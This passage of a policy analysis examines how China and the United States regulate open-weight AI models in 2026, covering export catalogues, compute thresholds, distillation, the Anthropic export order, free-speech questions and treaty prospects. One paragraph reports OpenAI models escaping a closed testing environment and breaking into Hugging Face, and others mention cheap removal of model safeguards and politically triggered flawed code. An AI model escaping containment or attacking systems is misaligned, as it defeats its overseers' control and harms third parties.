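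The first sign that officials were considering limits came in early July 2026, when Reuters reported that authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models (carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). The commerce ministry led the talks, which covered both open and closed models, according to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026). Any measures might apply only to future models, or never take effect. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) noted that the options went as far as barring public release. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

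Chinese scholars had been debating the same question in public. At a round table that a branch of the Supreme People's Court held in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file paperwork. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed. Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Cheung and Wang wrote in August that Beijing was converging on some version of these tiers.

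On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would prohibit the export of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code. It would also restrict the export of technology for using AI to help find software vulnerabilities, so exporters would need a licence.

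A large model falls under the restrictions if it meets any one of three tests, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an analysis from a Chinese news magazine:

- its training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The compute test would hardly matter today. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, ten times as many as Kimi K2 used. But the parameter test counts all of a model's parameters, and K3's 2.8 trillion put it well above the threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but 荣 ranks it in the global top ten, which would be enough for it to be covered.

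The third test is unusual because it always covers the top ten models, however dangerous or harmless they are, whereas a fixed threshold covers more models as the technology improves. This helps a state keep track of its most valuable technology, but it is a poor way to identify models that could cause a catastrophe. If open models twice as capable as K3 became common, the test would not cover the eleventh-best.

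A model that meets one of the tests is not necessarily stuck in China. The ministry's spokesperson explained which activities count as exports to the Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*:

| What a Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access to a restricted model abroad through an app, a website or a connection for other software | Outside the controls |
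| Has already published the weights | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a new restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad | Subject to licensing |

The spokesperson said that an automatic licence would basically let a company export as soon as it reports. Models trained on sensitive data face stricter rules, whatever their size. Companies could not export a model trained on data the government classes as "core", and would need a licence for one trained on "important data". The automatic licence belongs to the restricted category, so it presumably would not let a company publish a core-data model.

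The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but one requirement took effect at once. Until the final catalogue is in force, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control (新华网, *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见*, 2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax did so within a week. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV as saying that the two had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese original, 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, says only that the companies registered and then completed their open releases and foreign licensing. It does not mention officials examining the models.

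The ministry gave safety as a main reason for the AI controls. Its spokesperson said that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could endanger national security and the common security of humanity if they obtained tools for generating malicious code. Supporters of a ban on releasing weights make a similar argument. But the rest of the draft, including its entries on chip design and solar panels, looks more like an effort to protect valuable know-how. 荣 traces the AI rules partly to Manus, an agent company that developed its technology in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the deal. That dispute was about an American company owning the technology rather than the public being able to download weights.

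As the columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes of the draft in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Beijing is making clear that it can shut off open models, though it is not doing so. Officials could always have stopped a company with a phone call. The new catalogue would also give them a legal definition of the models that matter, a register of who is exporting them and a licence requirement for each new open release. The ministry could then ban releases of the strongest models just by no longer granting licences automatically.

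### What could tip the balance

Before the draft appeared, Webster set out four hypotheses about what might make Beijing restrict open releases. Events since then are relevant to some of them.

**Domestic dissent.** Webster thinks the Communist Party is unlikely to turn against open models once dissidents can use them to get around censorship, though foreigners often guess that it will. Anyone who wants to reach a large audience in China must pass several identity checks and use platforms that the state monitors. Developers also train some political discipline into their models. Fine-tuning could probably remove it, but running a top model at full capacity can require millions of dollars in hardware, and the user would still have to spread the message on those same platforms. The ministry's explanation of the October draft does not mention dissent, but this only weakly supports Webster, because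 an export rule would be unlikely to address a domestic problem anyway.

**Cyberattacks.** Webster considers it entirely possible that cyberattacks would turn China against open weights. Chinese officials might not accept criminals or hostile states having a model with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, and a disaster traced to a Chinese model would damage the country's reputation, as the Covid pandemic did. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told the *South China Morning Post* that China may make "the same calculation as the US" as open models approach that level of skill (Shen, 2026). A Lawfare article predicts that regulators will step in because hackers will use open models in ways that embarrass the party.

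Webster gives two reasons why the moment may come later than outsiders expect. First, China was already very vulnerable to foreign hackers, so new AI tools change the kind of threat it faces more than the amount. Second, attackers need more than a model. Anthropic found so many flaws using Mythos partly because it had expert staff and enormous computing resources. An engineer at Z.ai made a similar point to Cheung and Wang: few people have the compute to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which has enough compute, already has better models.

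Both arguments have become weaker. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released by September, can build complete exploits without human help. An attacker therefore needs less expertise than before. A single attack does not need a data centre either. AISI's simulated attacks with open models cost little, and criminals can rent servers. Even so, Beijing did not prevent the release of GLM-5.3. A few weeks later, the ministries listed AI-generated malicious code as a prohibited export but kept the easy route for open source. The most important thing the final catalogue could clarify is how they would treat a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking.

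**Biological and chemical weapons.** Even a safe laboratory demonstration that a model can help someone design a new pathogen might frighten leaders into action. Webster stresses that they would have options other than banning publication, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data or training models to refuse. Refusals are a weak defence once the weights are public, but filtering the data should work better because a user would have to supply the missing knowledge. Chinese regulators already set rules for training data, so they might well try filtering first and ban publication only if that failed.

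**An American accident.** Chinese developers trail American ones by some months, and several Chinese experts told Webster that any extraordinary danger would therefore probably appear in the United States first. Beijing could then block its own companies' upcoming releases or demand specific fixes. This would explain why officials have so far been calm about open weights. During the lag of about five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, officials held consultations and drafted a rule but did not finish it. A shorter lag would leave them less time, and an accident involving a Chinese model already in circulation would give them no warning.

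Webster ends by cautioning that asking why China has not yet banned open weights assumes that it ought to want to. He compares this to the decades that American scholars spent asking why China had not become a democracy. His caution is fair, but since October the idea of limits no longer comes only from foreigners, as the ministry itself has named the improper spread of technology as a risk it wants to prevent.

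### Would China accept by treaty what it could impose at home?

Chinese leaders have said a good deal about global AI governance but very little about binding limits on models. Xi asked for "true multilateralism", an important role for the United Nations and a consensus-based global framework "at an early date". The commerce ministry's spokesperson said in October that China wants dialogue with all countries, based on mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit, to jointly address the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it. A release agreement would cover those problems, but neither Xi nor the spokesperson proposed one.

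China has a strong case against such an agreement. American companies keep their best models closed and have the chips to serve customers all over the world. A ban on publishing weights would formally treat the two countries the same, but it would do little harm to the United States and would deprive China of its main way around the chip controls. Xi's warning against putting one country's security before that of others applies easily to such a rule. To Chinese officials, signing could look like agreeing to preserve the American lead.

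玉渊谭天, the CCTV-linked account, also argues that open weights let more people judge whether a model is safe. Training a top model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer, so universities and governments everywhere could use public weights to look for dangers and build defences. The world would then not have to trust a few companies in one country. This is a serious point, particularly for states that no American laboratory would invite to inspect its models, but publishing weights is still irreversible. Giving other governments' testers private access before release would offer much of the same benefit, if China and the United States could agree on who the testers should be.

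Domestic regulation also gives Beijing discretion that a treaty would take away. The ministry can grant a licence to DeepSeek and delay one for Z.ai, change its thresholds when the market changes, and promise, as it has done, easier exports to members of the new organisation in Shanghai. It does not have to explain these choices to Washington or admit inspectors. Under a treaty, a Chinese official who made an exception for a favoured company would be breaking international law.

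MIRI's draft would put China's principles at odds with its interests. The draft's two-member council would give Beijing as much power as it could hope for, but China would find it hard to describe as multilateralism to the developing countries it is courting. The version with a fifteen-seat council fits Xi's speech much better, although a majority could outvote China on most matters.

The ministry's own explanation of the October draft does give China one reason to prefer an international rule. If the danger is that criminals or terrorists will obtain a tool for attacking Chinese infrastructure, the tool is just as dangerous whether it comes from Z.ai or from an American or French developer. China's export controls cover only Chinese developers, and they would also drive some of those developers' users to foreign competitors. So the more tightly Beijing restricts its own releases, the more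 it gains from binding other countries, and it is more likely to take a treaty seriously once it has begun to refuse licences than while it grants them automatically.

China's position would also depend on the threshold. Beijing seems unlikely to agree to a ban at 10^24 FLOP, which would cover most of its companies' important models. A ban at 10^26, the figure in China's own draft, would let Chinese companies keep publishing weights for a while, and officials could present the treaty as an extension of a standard that China wrote first.

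In September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Lu thinks safety may be one of the few areas where their interests start to overlap. An early test would be whether they can agree on which capabilities make a model too dangerous to publish, because that can't be determined from China's top-ten ranking.

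## Why does the United States promote its own open models and distrust China's?

American officials want developers everywhere to build on American technology, and releasing models that anyone can download for free is a good way to spread it. They distrust Chinese open models partly because developers could come to build on Chinese technology instead. By December 2026 the US government had concentrated on denying Chinese developers advanced chips and the outputs of American models, both of which they use for training. It had not restricted the publication of model weights, American or Chinese.

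### Washington's case for openness

A 2024 Commerce Department report by NTIA advised against restricting open weights. According to its chapter *Geopolitical Considerations*, foreign governments and companies that can use American open models may not spend the money to develop their own, and developing countries may use fewer models from America's rivals. But a rival's army could run American weights on its own computers, where no American company could see what it was doing, and so get some of the benefit of the chips that export controls deny it. NTIA could not tell how much difference this would make.

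In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes it as a framework for controlling the worldwide spread of AI models and large clusters of chips. The rule created an export category for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold China's ministries chose for their October 2026 draft. The rule exempted published weights, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls this gap effectively unsolvable.

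The weights control never had much effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that contained the control. In November 2026 the administration formally removed most of the rule, including the category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models more strongly than NTIA had, and it gave several reasons. Start-ups can adapt an open model without depending on a closed provider, and businesses and government agencies can use one on sensitive data that they can't send to a vendor. Academics need access to weights for rigorous experiments. Open models could also become global standards in business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value". The plan left developers to decide whether to release a model and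 promised them a supportive environment, including easier access to computing power.

Only the geostrategic reason depends on who made the model. A start-up or university gets as much from Alibaba's Qwen as from an American model of the same quality, and Chinese models are often cheaper or better. American companies publish open models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Reflection AI's Beam, but a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found no American open-weight model that was competitive at the price and performance customers want.

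### What worries officials about Chinese models

The two committees published their report on 20 November 2026. The chairmen compare Chinese AI to Huawei's telecoms equipment. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI models would be harder to remove, because people can rename them, modify them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

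Chinese models are already in common use. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Airbnb's customer service agent uses Qwen and that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. Even a US government website for searching proposed regulations used an Alibaba model. Airbnb said it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs the Chinese ones only through American providers.

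The chairmen worry about what could happen once companies depend on the models. They point to stricter licences like K3's and to Beijing's talks about limiting foreign access. The comparison with Huawei is weaker here, because a company that has already downloaded Kimi would lose only future versions.

Running a model on American servers does not remove every security risk, though. According to an article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when prompts touched on topics politically sensitive in China. This may be a side effect of political training rather than deliberate sabotage, but ordinary tests miss this kind of fault. Thomson Reuters, which also uses Qwen, says it substantially retrained the model before using it.

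The most serious worry is that hackers will use Chinese open models. The chairmen cite the finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, and estimate that removing its safeguards would take a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cite public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Unlike the fears about dependence and hidden flaws, the hacking risk applies just as much to an American open model of the same ability, and it is the only one of these problems that a release ban is designed to solve.

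### The dispute over Kimi K3

Officials had tried to restrict Chinese models before Kimi K3 appeared. Colleagues who opposed regulation blocked several such plans in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). By the summer of 2026, some of those colleagues had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. In June, Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to an export blacklist, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

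Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, close to the best American models in general ability. Within days the old plans were under discussion again.

| Option | How it would work | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | American exporters need a licence to supply the listed company | Talks about Moonshot were preliminary in July; no punitive action since |
| Liability for hosts | US companies may host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | Dropped in 2025; no reported decision since |
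| Supply-chain rule | The Commerce Department uses its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models | Dropped in 2025; no reported decision since |
| Procurement rules | Government buyers put pressure on suppliers that use Chinese models | Still under negotiation in August |
| Security warning | Agencies publicly discourage or warn about Chinese developers | Three agencies issued one about distillation in September |
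| Disclosure | Companies post their use of Chinese models on their websites | Under discussion |

The Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, may be of limited use against open models. It restricts what Americans send to a company, and downloading a free file sends the company nothing. American companies have continued to use Z.ai's models since it was listed in January 2025, although a source told Axios that listing a laboratory would effectively cut off American access to its models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* similarly calls the idea of using export controls on imports "puzzling". A listing could still deter American customers and make it harder for the developer to buy American technology.

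In the week after the launch, officials began to distinguish open models from the way Chinese companies had supposedly made them. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, wrote that legitimate distillation is vital to open innovation but that covert distillation on an industrial scale is theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) noted that this distinction could allow action against Chinese companies without broad limits on open weights. Uren (2026) thought new Entity List designations seemed certain in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Four months later, Reuters reported that officials had still taken no punitive action.

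Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 companies and organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. OpenAI and Google joined after initially abstaining. The signatories concede that open weights carry distinct risks but oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to fund computing and shared training resources, and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms".

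An incident that month supports their point about defence. OpenAI models had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, the models' safeguards blocked them because the analysis involved real attack code. The staff instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model without a vendor's filters, but weaker evidence that everyone should have the weights, since a company could license an unfiltered model privately to vetted security teams.

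Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He said that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also disputed the letter's claim that openness favours defenders. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to deploy.

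Amodei instead called for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His point about legitimate businesses is a good argument against banning the use of Chinese models, but not against banning their publication, which would aim to keep the weights from criminals too. Mandatory testing could also block the open release of some models. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so a developer whose model failed the tests might have to keep the weights private, unless new training methods solve that problem, as Amodei hopes.

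Both camps had commercial reasons for their positions. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors, and critics saw the same motive in Anthropic's absence from the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. But many signatories make money from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and cloud companies such as Together AI and Fireworks charge to host them.

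### What the government decided

On 4 August the White House showed companies the framework that President Trump had ordered in June for testing advanced models before release. Companies may give the government access for a 30-day review. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models once released. Officials told industry representatives that they might add open models later, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

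Moonshot was unlikely to join a voluntary scheme, because it has little to gain from the American government's goodwill. But the exemption means an American company with a closed model may have to wait a month while a Chinese competitor publishes immediately. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

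By November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing the disclosure rule. Its supporters hoped to discourage reliance on Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing. John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on China, welcomed the idea. The rule would let customers and investigators see where Chinese models are in use, but it would not limit who can download them.

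### Chips and model outputs

American chip controls apply to Chinese developers whether or not they publish their weights. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has generally tightened limits on selling advanced chips to China. In January 2026, however, it eased them by reviewing licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case rather than presuming a refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. After K3 appeared, BIS said it was investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms had access to restricted chips, according to Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*.

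Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China. Data centres that were already providing such computing have 90 days to obtain a licence. Because of concerns about diversion, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

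BIS counts computing as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 has a score of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

760 H100s would take about six weeks to match Kimi K2's main training run, five months to reach 10^25 FLOP and four years to reach 10^26, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume for the chips. So a Chinese company could still train a model like K2 on rented chips without crossing the limit, but it would struggle with a much larger run. It might also rent from several data centres, so the rule counts the combined capacity of linked sites that work as one.

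Even perfect enforcement would leave every published Chinese model in circulation. It could also give Chinese companies more reason to publish, since they already publish partly to make up for a chip shortage.

Measures against distillation focus on the other input. In April 2026 Kratsios accused organisations, most of them based in China, of using proxy accounts to extract the abilities of American models. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, in a joint advisory. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies allege that Moonshot used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3, and that Chinese developers spread their requests over many accounts and platforms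 to avoid detection. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think Beijing tacitly encourages it but does not direct it.

Moonshot denies distilling K3 from other companies' models. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced K3 much. The American government had kept Fable 5 offline for most of the second half of June, only weeks before K3's launch. The other 17 models could still have contributed a lot. But if Chinese laboratories are progressing mainly through their own methods, blocking distillation will slow them less than officials hope. The advisory recommends that government, companies and allies share information, which may help catch fraudulent accounts but does not punish anyone.

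### The order against Anthropic and what it means for open releases

The government's strongest action against AI models in 2026 targeted closed American ones. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by shutting off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

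The order's legal form matters for open models. Export regulations let the department tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, without first publishing a general rule. An essay in the Harvard Law Review discusses whether a company has exported anything when a foreigner prompts a model and receives a reply. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented extension of export law to the mere use of a model.

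Posting weights online looks more like an ordinary export than answering a prompt does, because the foreign user receives the model itself. If the Commerce Department can stop Anthropic from answering a question from Toronto, it could try to stop Meta or Nvidia from posting weights that people in Toronto will download. The effect would be harsher for open developers, because they could comply only by not publishing, while a closed developer can in theory check its customers' nationality.

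American export regulations generally exclude published technology and software, so the department would have to act before the weights appeared online. It could also narrow the exclusion, as it did in 2020 for files that let people print guns at home. Open developers can take little comfort from the testing framework, because its assurance covers open models only "once they've been released".

The administration has given no sign that it plans to use the power this way, and doing so would contradict its own Action Plan. But the precedent may discourage an American company from spending hundreds of millions of dollars on an open model close to the frontier, since a letter could arrive the day before release. Policy groups on the left and right already think voluntary testing has become compulsory in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto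 Licensing System* argues this, as does the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), which points out that OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The episode shows other countries that an American administration can restrict a model within a day and reverse the decision less than three weeks later. A treaty partner would therefore probably want a statute from Congress rather than the administration's promise to send letters.

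### Is publishing weights protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. A law that required a license to release weights would therefore face a court challenge as soon as the government refused to let someone publish a model.

The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued the government for requiring a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. A panel of appeal judges ruled in 1999 that the requirement was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court reached a final decision.

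Weights may not deserve the same First Amendment protection as source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. A person can't learn what the developer meant by reading a billion numbers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

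An article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that a language model is a model of human expression and so has a claim to be "pure speech" itself. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that it has a compelling reason for the restriction and that no narrower rule would be enough. Another Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, takes a middle position. It questions whether a chatbot's opinions are anyone's speech, but accepts that some laws on AI systems, weights or outputs could be unconstitutional.

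Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for a general-purpose model that is dangerous because of what it can do, such as break into computers. But under strict scrutiny, the choice of threshold would matter a lot. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would cover dozens of models that nobody has shown to be dangerous, so a judge could easily imagine a narrower rule. A ban on models that tests had shown could help with biological weapons would be much easier to defend.

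A treaty would not solve the problem, because under American law it cannot override constitutional rights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court's decisions on film censorship suggest that these protections might be a quick decision, prompt review by a court and a duty on the government to justify any refusal. They would complicate an international agreement, because the government would have to show a judge test evidence that it may want to keep secret, and China would have to accept that an American court could allow a release that both governments wanted to stop.

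Anthropic complied with the June order, so the dispute produced no ruling on whether AI models are speech. Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes Dean Ball, an AI policy specialist, asking who outside the laboratories would have the right to sue. A release ban would make that question easier to answer, because a university, a non-profit or an individual programmer who wanted to publish a covered model could challenge the law. Such a plaintiff might also be more sympathetic than a large company.

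### How each faction might respond to a reciprocal ban

Suppose China offered to forbid publication of model weights above some threshold if the United States did the same. The American debate has mostly been about whether to restrict Chinese models, so each group's likely response to the offer is inferred from what it has said about those restrictions.

**National security officials** would have good reason to be interested in an agreement to stop publishing the best open models. The strongest American models are closed, so the United States would give up little, while China would stop releasing near-frontier hacking tools to the public. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widespread use of Chinese systems gives the Communist Party leverage over other countries. A ban would slow one way those systems spread. But officials who believe that Chinese laboratories steal American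 technology would doubt Beijing's promises. A ban would also not prevent what Amodei considers the greater danger, a powerful model that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. The House committees' recommendations include building an American alternative to Chinese open models, which is hard to reconcile with such an agreement.

**Advocates of open models** would probably see the offer as a way for closed laboratories to win restrictions through diplomacy that they could not win at home. Sacks describes those laboratories as a duopoly in revenue, and a ban would remove the competitors that keep their prices down. The industry letter leaves room for a narrow agreement, since its signatories accept protections against demonstrated harms. They would want evidence that a particular kind of model was dangerous, and many would object to any threshold based only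 on compute.

**Closed developers** would gain commercially from international limits on open models, but they might not support them. OpenAI and Google signed the letter against restrictions, and both publish some open models. A ban at the level of their strongest closed models would do them almost no harm. Anthropic is closer to supporting an international rule than either company. Amodei writes that mandatory testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. He would probably prefer testing models above a compute threshold to banning them all.

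**Open developers** have mixed interests. Nvidia would lose customers for its chips if fewer people could run strong models on their own hardware. Companies that build on Kimi or Qwen would lose access to future versions. But an American developer such as Reflection AI might find it easier to compete if Chinese companies could not publish anything much stronger than its own models. The limit would also apply to its own future releases, so it would care a great deal about how quickly the threshold rose.

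In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose a trade that might appeal to more than one of these groups. The leading laboratories could cooperate on security without risking antitrust penalties. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the risks. The testing requirement resembles Amodei's, and open-model advocates would get a steady supply of American weights. The plan is purely domestic, but Washington could ask China to apply the same tests to its own releases, and neither country would have to stop publishing.

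## What has the United States refused and accepted internationally since 2025?

Since early 2025 the Trump administration has opposed giving the United Nations or any other international body authority over AI. But in 2026 it set up a dialogue with China on the risks of advanced AI, agreed to a channel for reporting incidents, and joined a statement supporting open-source models. None of these agreements limits what a company may publish, but they hint at what kind of limit an American president might accept.

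### Refusals in Paris, New York and New Delhi

Vice President JD Vance set out the new administration's position at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He argued that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should check whether they would mainly protect it from competitors. American supporters of open models make the same argument about closed laboratories. Vance also warned other countries against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian states, a clear reference to China.

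About 60 countries, including France, China and India, endorsed the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The declaration was non-binding, so opposition to binding rules cannot fully explain the American refusal. Vance's speech suggests that the administration disliked the summit's whole approach, which it associated with European regulation and what he called ideological bias.

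The AI Action Plan of July 2025 objected that international efforts had too often promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape technical standards. It told American officials to argue against these things inside the UN, the G7, the G20 and other bodies, but did not tell them to leave.

At the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He instead wanted cooperation between statesmen and the independence of nations. He left open what two independent governments might agree between themselves.

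The administration applied this position even to a body that cannot make rules. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel, without a vote, to assess evidence on AI. In February 2026 it voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach and said AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". The administration seems to have feared that scientific advice from the UN would lead to UN rules.

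Later that month, Kratsios told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI. He offered other countries American technology instead, and said that real AI sovereignty means owning and using the best technology available. Still, a year after the Paris summit, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, a multilateral text on AI that created no obligations.

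### The Chengdu Statement

On 23 July 2026, ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) met in the Chinese city of Chengdu and issued a statement on digital technology and AI. APEC has 21 members, including the United States, China, Japan and Indonesia, but not India, France or the Gulf states. It works by consensus, and its members' commitments are voluntary.

In paragraph 15 of the statement, the ministers encourage members to "support open-source models and projects that employ strong security assurance" while respecting security, data protection and intellectual property (APEC, 2026). They also note the "important role of trusted open-source approaches" in innovation. Another statement, which APEC issued at an AI forum the next day, repeats the sentence about security assurance word for word.

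The agreement came a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, while officials in Washington were discussing sanctions against Chinese developers. Both governments could accept the text because each could interpret it in its own way. China could cite it as American support for open source. American officials could cite the words "trusted" and "security assurance" when discouraging the use of Chinese models, and the clause on intellectual property when complaining about distillation.

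The ministers did not define "strong security assurance". Their statement lists data breaches, online scams and deliberate misuse of AI as risks but does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, so they probably meant ordinary software security, such as checking that a model has no hidden flaws. A stricter reading would be hard for any open model to satisfy, because the assurance is supposed to last "through development and deployment", and once the weights are public the developer cannot control how others deploy them.

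On either reading, the statement would not stop its members from agreeing to a release limit later. A government could support open models in general and still require tests before publication, or block the release of a model that failed them. A ban on releasing models above a fixed level of training compute would fit less well with the statement, since it would apply regardless of a model's security assurance. The ministers also acknowledged their members' "different approaches" to AI policy, and a member that took a stricter approach would not be breaking a promise.

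### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

Before he received Xi at the White House on 24 September 2026, Trump played down the chances of new rules. He said he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi appeared to disagree. He urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline account of the meeting in The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

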